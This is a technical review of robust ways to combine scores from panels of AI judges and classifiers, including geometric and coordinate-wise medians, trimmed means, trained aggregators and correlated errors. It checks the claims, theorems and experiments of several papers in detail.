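If the vectors from three members form a triangle with an angle of 120° or more, their geometric median is the vector at that corner. Otherwise, it is the point inside the triangle from which the lines to the three corners meet at 120°. If two members return identical vectors, the geometric median is that vector, whatever the third returns.

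### The Weiszfeld iteration

For larger panels there is no general formula, so software finds the geometric median by repeated weighted averaging, a method that Endre Weiszfeld published in 1937:

1. Start at the mean of the vectors.
2. Calculate each vector's distance from the current point.
3. Give each vector a weight of one divided by its distance.
4. Move to the weighted average of the vectors.
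5. Repeat from step 2 until the point hardly moves.

The weights come from the condition that the pulls cancel, Σ(z − yᵢ)/‖z − yᵢ‖ = 0. Solving for the z in the numerators gives z = Σwᵢyᵢ / Σwᵢ, with wᵢ = 1/‖z − yᵢ‖. Because the weights depend on z, the calculation has to be repeated several times. If z equals a member's vector, that vector's weight becomes infinite, so Acharya and colleagues set a small minimum distance.

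In the paper's example, judges score two attributes from 0 to 5 and the true scores are (2.5, 2.5). Three competent judges give vectors near the truth, and a corrupted judge gives (0, 5). If the competent judges give (2, 2), (3, 2) and (2.5, 3), the mean of all four vectors is (1.88, 3.00). The competent judges' distances from the mean are 1.01, 1.51 and 0.63, and the corrupted judge's is 2.74. The weights are the reciprocals of these distances, 0.99, 0.66, 1.60 and 0.36, and the weighted average is (2.20, 2.74).

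| Iteration | Corrupted judge's share of the weight | New point |
|---|---|---|
| Start (mean) | 25% | (1.88, 3.00) |
| 1 | 10% | (2.20, 2.74) |
| 2 | 6.2% | (2.31, 2.69) |
| 3 | 5.7% | (2.33, 2.68) |

The points converge to (2.33, 2.67). This is easy to check, because the geometric median of four points that form a convex quadrilateral is where its diagonals cross. For a panel of judges, the calculation takes microseconds, while each judge takes seconds to read the text.

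### Does (0, 5) defeat the coordinate-wise median?

Acharya and colleagues use this example to argue against the coordinate-wise median. They say that because 0 and 5 are both possible scores, a method that treats each attribute separately detects nothing unusual, whereas the geometric median responds to the vector's distance of 3.54 from the truth.

But the coordinate-wise median works without detecting anything unusual. The scores for the first attribute are 0, 2, 2.5 and 3, with a median of 2.25, and those for the second are 2, 2, 3 and 5, with a median of 2.5. The result, (2.25, 2.5), is 0.25 from the truth, compared with 0.24 for the geometric median and 0.80 for the mean. An ordinary median handles the 0 and the 5 well because they are the most extreme scores on their attributes.

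The geometric median does have an advantage in panels of three, though for a different reason. Suppose the competent judges give (2, 2) and (3, 3), and the third again gives (0, 5). The coordinate-wise median is (2, 3), which is 0.71 from the truth, while the geometric median is (2.21, 2.79), only 0.41 away. When the corrupted scores are extreme on every attribute, the coordinate-wise median takes each attribute's score from one competent judge or the other, so its distance from their midpoint is always half the distance between them. The geometric median is never further from the midpoint than that, and is usually closer. The advantage disappears if the competent judges agree.

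### Thresholds and units

The geometric median can do worse than the coordinate-wise median when each attribute has its own threshold. Suppose a panel scores answers from 0 to 5 for helpfulness and correctness, and rejects any answer with correctness below 3. Two honest judges disagree on helpfulness but agree on correctness, giving (1, 4) and (5, 4), and a corrupted judge gives (3, 0). The coordinate-wise median is (3, 4), so the panel accepts the answer. The geometric median is (3, 2.85), so the panel rejects it. The honest judges' disagreement on helpfulness reduced their combined influence on the correctness score.

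The geometric median also depends on the units. If the same judges scored correctness out of 10, their vectors would be (1, 8), (5, 8) and (3, 0), with a geometric median of (3, 6.85). That corresponds to 3.42 out of 5, and the panel would now accept. Acharya and colleagues list "affine equivariance" among the geometric median's properties, but their proof covers only shifts and rotations, not rescaling a single attribute. Rescaling matters more for judges' scores, because an operator may well change the scale of one attribute but has no reason to rotate helpfulness into coherence. The coordinate-wise median handles rescaling correctly, since stretching an attribute stretches its median by the same factor.

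The coordinate-wise median is therefore better for a panel that applies a separate threshold to each attribute. The geometric median suits an operator who wants one estimate of the whole vector, for example to compare two chatbots, provided the attributes use comparable scales. The two medians also give members different incentives to misreport, which the section on adversaries covers.

### The trimmed mean and the Tukey median

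A trimmed mean discards some of the scores and averages the rest. For a single attribute, the usual version drops the k lowest and the k highest, so it tolerates k corrupted scores. The operator has to choose k in advance. If k is too small, corrupted scores remain in the average, and if k is too large, uncorrupted scores are discarded needlessly. In a panel of three, the only nonzero choice is k = 1, which leaves the median.

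Acharya and colleagues define a version for vectors that discards the given fraction that lies furthest from the sample mean. Corrupted vectors also move that mean, so they can survive the trimming while honest vectors are discarded. Suppose a single attribute has honest scores of 0, 0 and 0 and corrupted scores of 5 and 10. The mean is 3, which is closer to 5 than to 0. Trimming two scores therefore removes the 10 and one of the honest zeros, leaving an average of 1.67. Trimming two of five scores doesn't protect against two corrupted ones, and without a fixed scale the error could be arbitrarily large.

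The Tukey halfspace median, which John Tukey introduced in 1975, is the point that lies deepest within a set of vectors. With two attributes, a point's depth is the smallest number of vectors on either side of a line through the point, over all such lines, with vectors on the line counted as being on both sides. With more attributes, planes or hyperplanes replace the lines. If many points tie for deepest, the median is usually the centre of the region they form.

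According to Acharya and colleagues, the Tukey median has a breakdown point of one half in any number of dimensions and is statistically better than the geometric median, but is too hard to compute. The claim about breakdown is wrong in two or more dimensions. If three vectors form a triangle, every point in the triangle has a depth of one, so all these points tie. Their centre is the mean of the three vectors, so on a panel of three the Tukey median is no safer than the mean.

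The claim also fails for large panels. Suppose all the corrupted members give the same distant vector. The depth of that location then equals the number of corrupted members. For any other point, the line through it and the distant vector has at most about half of the honest vectors on one side, and tilting the line slightly around the point excludes the distant vector from that side. The point's depth is therefore at most about half the number of honest members. Once the corrupted members make up a third of the panel, their location is at least as deep as any other point.

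Computing the Tukey median is hard when there are many vectors and many attributes, but 13 judges form only 8,192 subsets, and a computer can go through them all. A small panel should still avoid the Tukey median because it is fragile.

### What the theorems prove

Contamination can bias the mean without limit unless scores stay within a fixed scale. Acharya and colleagues derive this from the formula for the bias, (1/n)Σεᵢ(μᵢ − y), where εᵢ is the probability that member i is corrupted and μᵢ is the average of its corrupted vectors when the truth is y.

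If software clips every score to between 0 and K, the bias on any attribute is at most εK, where ε is the average contamination rate. On HelpSteer 2's scale from 0 to 4, the bound is 0.4 points at 10% contamination and 1.2 points at 30%.

The guarantee for the geometric median starts from a geometric lemma by Stanislav Minsker (2015). If all but a fraction α of the vectors lie within a distance r of some point z, with α below one half, the geometric median lies within C·r of z, where

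C = (1 − α) / √(1 − 2α)

The proof treats each vector as pulling on the geometric median with one unit of force. Suppose the geometric median were further than C·r from z. From there, the ball of radius r around z would look small, so the vectors inside it would all pull in nearly the same direction, each with a force of more than α/(1−α) towards z. These vectors make up at least 1−α of the panel, so their combined pull would be more than α times the number of members. The others could pull back with at most that much force, so the pulls could not cancel, which contradicts the definition of the geometric median.

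For a panel of 2m+1 members of which m are corrupted, C equals (m+1)/√(2m+1). That is 1.15 for one corrupted member in three, 1.34 for two in five, and about 5.1 for 50 in 101. For any corrupted minority, the coordinate-wise median is guaranteed to stay within r of z on every attribute, and so within r√d overall when there are d attributes. With five attributes, this bound is 2.24r, which is weaker than the geometric median's bound until about 47% of the members are corrupted.

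To turn the lemma into a bound on the error, Acharya and colleagues need to know how closely honest vectors cluster around the truth. They assume that honest scores are right on average and that their noise has tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. They also allow a margin β for bad luck. With probability at least 1 − exp(−nβ²/2), the error of the geometric median is then at most

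C · σ(3.6√d + √(8 ln(2(1−ε)/β))), with α = ε + β in the formula for C

This bound is of little use for a real panel. With three members, 30% contamination and β at 10%, the theorem guarantees only a 1.5% probability that the bound holds. Raising that to 95% with the same contamination and β would take 600 members. Even without contamination, the guaranteed probability for three members stays below 32% for every permitted β. The bound is also loose. With five attributes and σ at one point, it is about 17 points, while the largest possible distance between two vectors on HelpSteer 2's scale is 8.9.

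For bounded scores, Acharya and colleagues offer a fallback that replaces the expression in σ with K√d. This is the full diagonal of the score space, and a geometric median of clipped scores can never be further than that from the truth. These theorems therefore give no reason to prefer the geometric median to the mean for clipped scores. The lemma gives a better reason, because it ensures that the result stays near the honest vectors whenever a majority of the panel agrees closely.

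### Do the two bounds match?

The second main theorem is a minimax lower bound, which limits how well any rule can do in the worst case. Whatever rule a panel uses, for some truth and some corruption consistent with the assumptions its expected error is at least

c · σ(√(d/n) + ε/(1−ε))

for some constant c. The first term is the noise that remains after a panel of n honest members pools its scores. The second does not shrink as the panel grows, and it comes from the argument in the previous section in which an adversary makes two different truths produce the same distribution of scores.

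Acharya and colleagues' upper bound contains no term that shrinks with n, so it does not match their lower bound on the rate σ√(d/n), although they state that it does. They acknowledge the problem in a remark in the appendix, where they call an earlier version of the theorem with the shrinking rate incorrect. But they still say the bounds match in the abstract, and they still claim convergence at that rate in the summary on the ICML conference site.

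No such rate is possible under the stated assumptions, even without corruption. Suppose an item's true harm is 1 and each honest judge independently gives it 0 with probability 80% and 5 with probability 20%. Each judge's expected score is 1, as the theorem requires, but the median of a large panel is almost certainly 0, and adding judges does not remove this one-point error. The geometric median can approach the truth as the panel grows if honest noise is symmetric, but the theorem does not assume symmetry.

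The two bounds also differ in how they treat contamination. The paper's main text gives the gap as a factor of √d, or about 2.2 for five attributes, and describes it as the trade-off for a method that computers can run quickly. Another appendix remark gives √d/ε instead, which is about 20 for five attributes at 10% contamination, ignoring constants.

A simulation suggests that the geometric median does much better than its guarantee. Acharya and colleagues generated honest vectors with five attributes and σ = 0.3, and placed 30% of the vectors at one point, ten units too high on every attribute. As the panel grew, the geometric median's error settled near 0.29. For the coordinate-wise median, the maximum-bias formula from the previous section gives an error of 0.17 on each attribute and 0.38 overall. The geometric median therefore has a modest advantage against this attack, which shifts every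 attribute at once.

### Injecting errors into real scores

In the main experiments, 13 open-weight models with 4 billion to 675 billion parameters scored items from three benchmarks. HelpSteer 2 supplied 1,000 answers with human grades on five attributes. UltraFeedback supplied another 1,000, with grades from GPT-4 on four attributes. HelpSteer 3 supplied 100 multilingual comparisons of two answers, each reduced to a single preference score, so its geometric and coordinate-wise medians are the same.

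Acharya and colleagues then formed panels of three from these judges and replaced individual judges' vectors at random, at rates from 0 to 50%. They tried four kinds of replacement:

- all zeros, as when software cannot read a judge's output;
- the mirror image of the true scores, so that a 4 becomes a 0;
- a random mixture of the lowest and highest scores across the attributes;
- values far outside the scale, from a distribution so heavy-tailed that it has no mean.

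They measured the root mean squared error (RMSE), which weights large errors more heavily than an average error would.

Out-of-scale values produced the most dramatic results. At a 40% corruption rate on HelpSteer 2, the mean's RMSE was about 4,951 and the geometric median's was about 9.2, which is also useless on a scale from 0 to 4. At that rate, 35% of items have at least two corrupted judges out of three, which is too many for any median to handle. Clipping the scores to the scale would have kept both errors at 4 or below on every attribute.

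The random mixture of extremes is a fairer test because every score stays within the scale. On HelpSteer 2 at a 30% corruption rate, a panel of three models with 38 billion parameters in total had an RMSE of 1.18 with the geometric median and about 1.45 with the mean, a reduction of 19%. The coordinate-wise median did worse than the geometric median on this kind of corruption, but about as well on the others. According to the conference summary, error falls by one to three orders of magnitude on both this type of attack and the out-of-scale ones, but the 19% reduction does not support that claim for this type.

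The same panel also beat Mistral-Large-3, a single model with 675 billion parameters, which had an RMSE of 1.55. In that comparison, 30% of the large model's scores were corrupted too, and a single judge has no other scores to offset them. Most of the panel's lead came from the aggregation, since the same three judges with a plain mean had an RMSE only 0.10 lower than the large model's.

The first section described a near tie between the mean and the geometric median on zeros and mirror images. Acharya and colleagues attribute it to corruption that preserves the mean, but zeros do not preserve the mean of scores whose true value is 3. A more likely reason is that corrupted judges who all return the same vector become a majority once there are two of them.

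Suppose honest scores are exactly right, every corrupted score is zero, and each of three judges is corrupted independently with probability ε. For a true score of s, the expected squared error is s²(ε² + ε(1−ε)/3) for the mean and s²(3ε² − 2ε³) for the median. The median has the smaller error only when ε is below 1/6. At ε = 0.3 and a true score of 3, the RMSE is 1.20 for the mean and 1.39 for the median, because when two judges are corrupted the mean is only partly wrong but the median is completely wrong. With the random extremes, by contrast, two corrupted judges rarely agree, and on five attributes they return the same vector only once in 32 times.

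Without injected corruption, the geometric median's RMSE was typically 0.9% and at most 6.4% higher than the mean's. Acharya and colleagues describe this extra error as an insurance premium and recommend the geometric median as the default. That is reasonable if a panel may return extreme vectors and nobody clips them. For clipped scores, the benefit depends on how the judges fail, and there may be none when identical failures are common.

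### How often judges fail by themselves

Some judge outputs were unreadable even without tampering. For the 13 open-weight judges, the average rate was 0.6% on HelpSteer 2 and 3.4% on HelpSteer 3, where one judge's output was unreadable for 33% of the items. UltraFeedback had almost no such failures.

Acharya and colleagues identify the judge with the 33% format-failure rate as Gemma-4B, the smallest model in the pool, but their own chart contradicts this. It shows no rate above 16% for any of the 13 open-weight judges, and the rates average exactly the 3.4% that they report. The 33% must then belong to one of three Claude models, which scored only HelpSteer 3 and served on none of the panels. If so, small models are not necessarily the most likely to break the format. The 33% also comes from only 100 items, so that judge's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 24% to 43%.

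These failures are common enough to justify the first section's recommendation to ask the judge again. Acharya and colleagues did not test how well the geometric median handles them, because they dropped unreadable outputs in the runs without corruption and replaced them with injected vectors in the others.

### What injected corruption leaves out

The experiments corrupted each judge's scores independently of the other judges and of the item. Real failures may well cluster on difficult or unusual texts, which would corrupt a majority of judges on the same item more often than independent failures at the same rate. Failed judges may also produce similar scores. If the same software turns every unreadable output into zeros, two failed judges agree perfectly, and the geometric median had no clear advantage in that case.

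The injected errors also differ from the faults that judges are known to have. Producing a mirror image of the true scores requires access to those scores, which no malfunctioning judge has. Giving everything top marks is one of the failures that motivated the work, but Acharya and colleagues tested that failure only in a two-attribute simulation, not on the benchmarks.

This kind of test also misses smaller, permanent biases. On UltraFeedback, the Claude models scored truthfulness 0.5 to 0.8 points below the reference, while several smaller open-weight models scored it about as far above. The contamination model assumes that an uncorrupted judge is right on average, so it does not properly account for a judge that is slightly too strict on every item. If two of three members are biased in the same direction, the median will be too. The reference grades on UltraFeedback come from GPT-4, so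 a low error there shows agreement with GPT-4 and does not reveal GPT-4's own biases.

All the judges used one rubric format with randomness set to zero, so the results do not show how a different prompt would affect the judges. RMSE also does not measure how many wrong decisions a panel makes, because a one-point error can change a decision near a threshold but not far from it. The experiments did not count false rejections or false acceptances. Acharya and colleagues call a large test on naturally occurring failures the most important next step.

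## Medians of class probabilities

Some panels sort items into several classes, such as the topics of news articles or the kinds of harm in a text. Each member returns a vector of class probabilities, and the panel combines these vectors and chooses the class with the highest combined value. The coordinate-wise and geometric medians can both combine the vectors, but even a small error in the result can give the wrong class the highest value.

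Taking the median of each class's probabilities is equivalent to the median rule when there are two classes, but is more complicated with three or more. With two classes, each member's second probability is one minus its first, so if the panel has an odd number of members, the second median is also one minus the first. The panel picks the first class if its median is above one half.

### Medians that do not add up to one

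Suppose three members give (0.5, 0.5, 0), (0.5, 0, 0.5) and (0, 0.5, 0.5). The median for every class is 0.5, so the coordinate-wise median sums to 1.5. If each member is instead certain of a different class, all three medians are zero.

An operator can divide the medians by their total to make them add up to one. This keeps the medians in the same order, so the panel still picks the same class, but it can exaggerate the panel's confidence. If the members give (0.3, 0.7, 0), (0.3, 0, 0.7) and (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), the medians are 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1. After division the first class has 60%, although two of the three members gave it 30% and the mean is 47%. This matters if the panel acts only when its confidence exceeds a threshold.

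The entries of the geometric median always add up to one, because it is a weighted average of the members' probability vectors. For three members who are certain of different classes, it gives each class one third.

### Close to the honest average, but the wrong class

Dhasade and colleagues study such panels under the harshest corruption model from the first section, in which up to f members, chosen anew for each query, are corrupted. They compare each rule's output with a reference, the class that would have the highest average probability if every member were honest. The panel's error rate under attack is at most the reference's error rate plus the robustness gap, which is the share of queries on which corrupting f members could make the panel's answer differ from the reference.

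Their analysis uses a property called robust averaging. A rule has this property if, for every choice of n−f of the n vectors,

‖A − v̄‖² ≤ κV

where A is the rule's output, v̄ is the mean of the chosen vectors, V is their average squared distance from that mean, and κ is a constant that depends on the rule, n and f. Because the inequality holds for every choice, it holds for the honest vectors, even though the server does not know which ones they are. If the honest members agree exactly, V is zero and the output equals their common vector. Both medians have this property. So does the trimmed mean, applied to each class separately with f values dropped at each end.

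Robust averaging limits how far the output can be from the honest average, but even a small difference can change the predicted class. In a counterexample from the paper, with its free parameter set to 0.02, three honest members give (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0.5, 0.44, 0.06). Their average is (0.5, 0.48, 0.02), so the first class has the highest probability. The vector (0.48, 0.5, 0.02) is only 0.028 away, but its highest probability is for the second class. Reducing the parameter can bring the two vectors arbitrarily close together, and the predicted classes still differ.

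The second vector is hypothetical and does not come from any particular rule. The coordinate-wise median of these three members is (0.5, 0.44, 0), which gives the correct class. But if an attacker makes the first member return (0, 1, 0), two of the three vectors are identical and both medians give the second class.

### The margin condition

A guarantee about the class therefore has to take into account the margin, the difference between the two highest average probabilities. The panel's choice cannot change if no class's probability moves by half the margin or more. Dhasade and colleagues bound this movement for the trimmed mean in two steps. The first is the distance from the trimmed mean to the average of the n−f uncorrupted members, and the second is the distance from that average to the one that all n members would have given if honest. Both are proportional to σₓ, the standard deviation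 of the members' honest probabilities on the item, taken for the class on which they disagree most. The theorem states that the robustness gap is at most the share of queries for which

margin < 2(√(κn/(n−f)) + √(f/(n−f))) σₓ

where κ = (6f/(n−2f))(1 + f/(n−2f)) for the trimmed mean.

The choice is thus safe when few members are corrupted, the honest members agree, and one class is well ahead. With 17 members, the margin must exceed about 1.8σₓ if one is corrupted, 5.6σₓ if four are, and 59σₓ if eight are. Since no margin can exceed 1, a guarantee against four corrupted members requires σₓ to be below 0.18.

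This condition is demanding. Suppose 16 of 17 honest members are certain of one class and the last is certain of another. The margin is 0.88 and σₓ is 0.24, so the theorem would require a margin of 1.32 and gives no guarantee. The trimmed mean is still safe here. If an attacker turns four of the 16 to the other class, trimming four values at each end gives the first class 0.89 and the second 0.11.

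The rank bound from the second section gives a sharper test for the coordinate-wise median. With 17 members and four corrupted, each class's median stays between its fifth-lowest and fifth-highest probabilities. The choice is safe if the winner's fifth-lowest probability is higher than every rival's fifth-highest. In the example, these two values are 1 and 0. Like the vote count, the test uses the probabilities as received.

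The plain mean also has a simple guarantee. A corrupted member can at most switch from certainty of one class to certainty of another, which reduces the margin by no more than 2/n. With four of 17 members corrupted, the class with the highest mean therefore stays the same whenever the honest margin exceeds 0.47. As with clipped scores, this leaves robust rules less room to improve on the mean.

### A trained aggregator

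Dhasade and colleagues train a small neural network on the server's labelled items to combine the members' vectors, rather than applying the same fixed rule to every pattern of probabilities. The network is a DeepSet, so its output does not depend on the order of its inputs. One part converts each member's vector into a list of features, the network averages these lists, and a second part converts the average into class probabilities.

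To prepare it for corruption, they use adversarial training:

1. Take a labelled item and choose between one and f members at random.
2. Replace those members' probabilities with the most misleading ones that 50 steps of optimisation can find.
3. Repeat this for many random choices of members and record the largest error.
4. Adjust the network to reduce that error.

There are 3,213 ways to choose one to four of the 17 members, and 300 of these are sampled each time during training.

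At inference, the trained network replaces the average of the features with a trimmed mean. The paper calls this combination DeepSet-TM. Trimming during training as well would slow training.

A version of the margin theorem holds for this network, with an additional factor for how much the network can amplify changes in its inputs. The published constant is too small because the proof treats each internal feature as if it depended on the probability of only one class. Without that assumption, a factor of √2 becomes √p, where p is the number of features. The general conclusion still holds, but the required margin may be considerably larger.

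### Seventeen members, four of them corrupted

The main experiments used CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (photographs in 100 classes) and AG-News (news articles in four topics). The 17 members trained on unequal shares of the data, so each was more accurate on some classes than others. Four members then attacked in six different ways.

The paper introduces the Strongest Inverted Attack, which aims to make the panel output the runner-up class. When the attacker knew the aggregation rule, this attack reduced accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 80.0% without corruption to 56.0% for the mean, from 73.6% to 62.9% for the coordinate-wise median, and from 77.0% to 59.6% for the geometric median. Among the fixed rules, the coordinate-wise median was the most robust to this attack on all three datasets.

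Another attack did much more damage to the fixed rules. It uses an optimiser to adjust the corrupted probabilities step by step against the known rule. The table gives each rule's lowest accuracy over all six attacks and, in brackets, over the other five.

| Rule | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | AG-News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 24.6% (42.7%) | 39.3% (56.0%) | 54.9% (72.6%) |
| Coordinate-wise median | 27.8% (49.3%) | 41.7% (62.3%) | 53.2% (74.1%) |
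| Geometric median | 25.4% (45.3%) | 39.0% (59.6%) | 52.6% (74.0%) |
| Trimmed mean | 27.2% (44.8%) | 44.9% (60.8%) | 55.3% (72.6%) |
| DeepSet-TM | 48.2% (51.4%) | 49.6% (63.7%) | 77.5% (77.5%) |

Against the optimised attack, the medians were hardly better than the mean, and on AG-News they were slightly worse. The number of corrupted members mattered more than the choice of fixed rule. With three corrupted members instead of four, the coordinate-wise median's lowest accuracy was about 9 to 11 points higher on each dataset.

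Dhasade and colleagues report in their abstract that their trained aggregator gains 4.7 to 22.2 points over existing rules. Most of this gain comes from the optimised attack, the kind of attack the aggregator was trained against. Over the other five attacks, the aggregator leads the best fixed rule by only 1.4 to 3.4 points. When they compare versions of their own aggregator, they leave out the optimised attack because it would favour the versions with adversarial training. The same concern applies to the comparison with the medians.

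The optimised attack is still a fair test of the medians, since a real attacker could use it, but it may be a poor test of the network. On AG-News, the network scored 83.2% against the optimised attack but only 77.5% against a simpler one. An attacker who can submit any probabilities could have submitted those of the simpler attack, so the optimiser evidently missed more damaging options. Dhasade and colleagues tripled the number of optimisation steps without reducing the network's accuracy, but more steps do not help if the optimiser is searching in the wrong direction. The network's worst-case accuracy could be well below the figures in the table.

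### What the medians lose without an attack

On CIFAR-100 without corruption, the coordinate-wise median scored 73.6%, compared with 80.0% for the mean and 79.6% for the trained aggregator. When the members' training data were more unequal, the coordinate-wise median fell further behind the mean, scoring 65.0% against 77.9%. The geometric median did better than the coordinate-wise median in both cases, scoring 77.0% and 73.7%.

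A likely reason is that a median ignores a well-informed minority. Suppose a picture shows a lorry. Two of five members were trained on many pictures of lorries and give probabilities of (0.9, 0.1, 0) for lorry, car and ship. The other three were trained on few lorries and give (0.3, 0.4, 0.3). The mean gives 0.54 to lorry and 0.28 to car, so it correctly predicts lorry. Both medians equal (0.3, 0.4, 0.3) and predict car. With 100 classes and uneven data, many classes will be well represented in only a minority of members' training sets.

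### Geometric medians of smoothed classifiers

An attacker may alter the item instead of the members' outputs. *CEAR* (Sadig, Maleki and colleagues, 2026) tests the geometric median against this threat, using panels of five image classifiers. Every member receives the altered image, so guarantees that assume only a minority of members are corrupted do not apply.

They rely instead on randomised smoothing, which adds random noise to many copies of an image and returns the class that the panel chooses most often. If a share p of the noisy copies gets that class, the answer provably stays the same for any change to the image up to size R = σΦ⁻¹(p), where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. In practice, p is a cautious estimate from a finite number of copies. Certified accuracy at radius R is the share of images that the panel classifies correctly with a guarantee that extends to at least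 R. With σ at 0.25, a radius of 0.5 requires about 97.7% of the noisy copies to get the same class.

In that setting on CIFAR-10, a panel of five networks that used the geometric median reached a certified accuracy of 51%, compared with 46% for an earlier weighted ensemble and 37% for a single smoothed classifier. The aggregation explains only part of this gain, since the same five networks scored 47% with a weighted average. That average weights each network in proportion to its certified accuracy on separate validation images, so it is close to a plain mean if the networks are about equally good.

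Sadig and colleagues conclude that the geometric median is better when the members are confident and the changes to the image are small, and that weighted averaging is better when confidence drops. On MNIST, at a radius of 1.5 and σ = 0.5, their full method certified 58% of images with weighted averaging and 44% with the geometric median. On CIFAR-10, at a radius of 1.0 and σ = 1.0, it certified 20% and 18%, respectively.

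But some of their comparisons change the networks as well as the aggregation. The 51% came from networks all trained with the same noise level, while the full method trains each network with a different level. On CIFAR-10, the geometric median did at least as well as weighting at every radius when the noise levels were equal, but weighting did at least as well at every radius when they varied. With varied noise and σ at 0.25, for example, weighting reached 76% at a radius of zero and the median reached 72%. Which aggregation method did better on CIFAR-10 therefore depended on how the networks were trained.

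The reversal does appear with the same networks on other data. On MNIST, with equal noise and σ at 1.0, the geometric median scored 69% and weighting 62% at a radius of 0.75, but at 1.25 the median scored 42% and weighting 49%. On TinyImageNet, a harder set of photographs, with σ at 0.25, both rules scored 37% at a radius of zero, while at 0.5 weighting scored 16% and the median 12%. Averaging reduces ordinary noise better than a median does, which could explain why averaging helps when all the members are unsure and none is badly wrong.

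### Choosing between a fixed median and a trained aggregator

A trained aggregator needs labelled items that resemble the ones it will judge. Dhasade and colleagues reserved 10% of the training data for this purpose. Because the aggregator learns from the outputs of particular members on a particular set of classes, an operator has to retrain it when the classes change and should at least retest it when a member is replaced. Training took a modest amount of time, about an hour and a half on each dataset for adversarial training and one to three minutes for ordinary training.

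A fixed median needs no labels, and its rank bound holds for any items and any attack on a minority of members. It is a better choice than a trained aggregator when labels are scarce or the members often change. It also suits panels whose honest members usually agree by a wide margin, because a trained aggregator could then recover little accuracy. Many panels of language-model judges that only accept or reject may well be like this, although none of these experiments tested such a panel.

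A trained aggregator is worth considering when each class is familiar to only a few members and the operator has plenty of labelled items, but it needs a defence. On CIFAR-100 with the more unequal data, a DeepSet with neither adversarial training nor trimming of its internal features fell to 30.8% accuracy in the worst of the five attacks, below the mean's 44.5% and the coordinate-wise median's 50.7%. Trimming alone raised it to 55.0%, and adding adversarial training brought it to 56.7%. On CIFAR-10, with data just as unequal, trimming alone raised the lowest accuracy only from 32.1% to 35.5%, and adding adversarial training brought it to 43.0%. An operator can add trimming to an existing trained aggregator without retraining it, but may still need adversarial training for much of the protection.

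## Members that make the same mistakes

The vote count limits the damage that a given number of corrupted members can do, but an operator also needs to know how often a majority errs on the same item. As in the first section's example, if five members each err independently on 10% of items, the majority is wrong on 0.86% of items.

A common cause, such as unfamiliar slang, might instead make all five members err on the same 5% of items. Each member's overall error rate is still 10% if it errs independently on about 5.3% of the other items, but the panel's error rate rises to 5.1%, six times as high as before. Adding members can lower that rate by only about 0.1 percentage points, because the common cause keeps it at 5% or more. Testing members one at a time would not reveal the difference, since each errs on 10% of items in both cases.

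Attackers can also craft items that fool many members, and changes in the items over time can lead members to make more of the same mistakes. Later sections cover both.

### The worst arrangement of errors

Shared errors can make a panel worse than a single member. Five members with an average error rate of 10% cast 0.5 wrong votes per item on average, and a wrong majority takes at least three. Wrong majorities can therefore occur on at most 0.5/3 of items, or 16.7%. For any odd n and an average error rate p below one half, the same argument gives a maximum of

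2p · n/(n+1)

Bax (2021) proves this bound in *Selecting a number of voters for a voting ensemble* without assuming anything about how the members' errors are related. At p = 10%, the bound is 15% for three members and approaches 20% as the panel grows.

A five-member panel is wrong when at least three members err on the same item. If each member errs on 10% of items, the panel's error rate is highest when exactly three members err on 16.7% of items and none errs on the rest. This happens, for example, if each of the ten possible trios errs together on a different 1.67% of items. Each member belongs to six trios and so errs on 10% of items. If no more than two members ever err on the same item, the panel is always right.

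Bax also considers drawing a smaller panel at random from a pool of models for each item. Adding voters reduces error on items that less than half of the pool gets wrong, and increases it on items that more than half gets wrong. In the worst arrangement of errors across a pool of five, one randomly chosen member errs on 10% of items, a random three on 11.7%, and all five on 16.7%. To choose a panel size, an operator can count how many models in the pool are wrong on each labelled item and calculate the expected error for every size from those counts. This gives steadier estimates than drawing random panels of each size and counting their mistakes.

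### Effective panel size

A common summary of dependence is the effective panel size, the number of independent members that would give the same reduction in error. Suppose each member's score has an error with variance σ², and the errors of any two members have correlation γ. The variance of the mean score is the sum of n variances and n(n−1) covariances, divided by n²:

(nσ² + n(n−1)γσ²) / n² = σ²(1 + (n−1)γ) / n

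The mean of m independent scores has variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives

effective panel size = n / (1 + (n−1)γ)

Leslie Kish published this formula for survey sampling in 1965. With γ at 0.5, five members are worth 1.67 independent ones and nine are worth 1.8. The effective size approaches 1/γ as n grows, so no panel with γ at 0.5 can be worth more than two independent members.

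The formula is most useful when the result is an average over many votes. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), ten judges compared good answers with worse ones, and the judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.21. The preference for the good answers was significant in 79% of random 100-item sets from one category of the test when all 1,000 votes in a set were treated as independent, but in only 52% when each item was treated as one observation.

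### What carries over to the median

The formula gives the variance of a mean, but the ceiling also holds for the median when errors are normal and equally correlated. Each member's error can then be split into a shared part with variance γσ² and an independent part with variance (1−γ)σ². The shared part shifts every score, and therefore the median, by the same amount. As the panel grows, the effects of the independent parts cancel out and the median's variance approaches γσ², as the mean's does.

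Correlation also shrinks the mean's advantage over the median on ordinary noise. For a panel of five, the median's variance is 43% higher than the mean's when members are independent, but only 7% higher at γ = 0.5, because most of the remaining error is then shared and neither rule can reduce it.

For votes to accept or reject, the effective size is a poor guide to how often the majority is wrong, because it describes only how much the share of wrong votes varies. In the worst arrangement above, two members' errors have a correlation of 0.44, which gives an effective size of 1.80, and the panel errs on 16.7% of items. With the common cause that misleads all five members, the correlation is 0.47 and the effective size is slightly smaller, at 1.73, but the panel errs on only 5.1% of items.

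Hossain and colleagues produced a similar effect on real votes. They reversed the reference labels of 20% of 2,000 answer pairs, choosing pairs where the judges most influenced by answer order had strongly supported the original loser. The majority was wrong on at least 98.8% of the altered pairs, but the effective size rose from 3.4 to 6.0.

### Correlated scores and correlated errors

Acharya and colleagues found that pairs of their judges had an average correlation of 0.49 on both HelpSteer 2 and HelpSteer 3, and 0.71 on UltraFeedback. Using the formula, they conclude that no panel of such judges can be worth more than about 2.0 independent judges on the two HelpSteer benchmarks, or about 1.4 on UltraFeedback.

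But these are correlations between raw scores, and the formula requires correlations between errors. Two perfect judges would have a raw correlation of 1 because both would give the true scores. The 0.71 may simply mean that the answers in UltraFeedback vary more in quality. Acharya and colleagues attribute it partly to that benchmark's GPT-4 reference grades, but those grades aren't used to calculate the correlation between two judges' scores.

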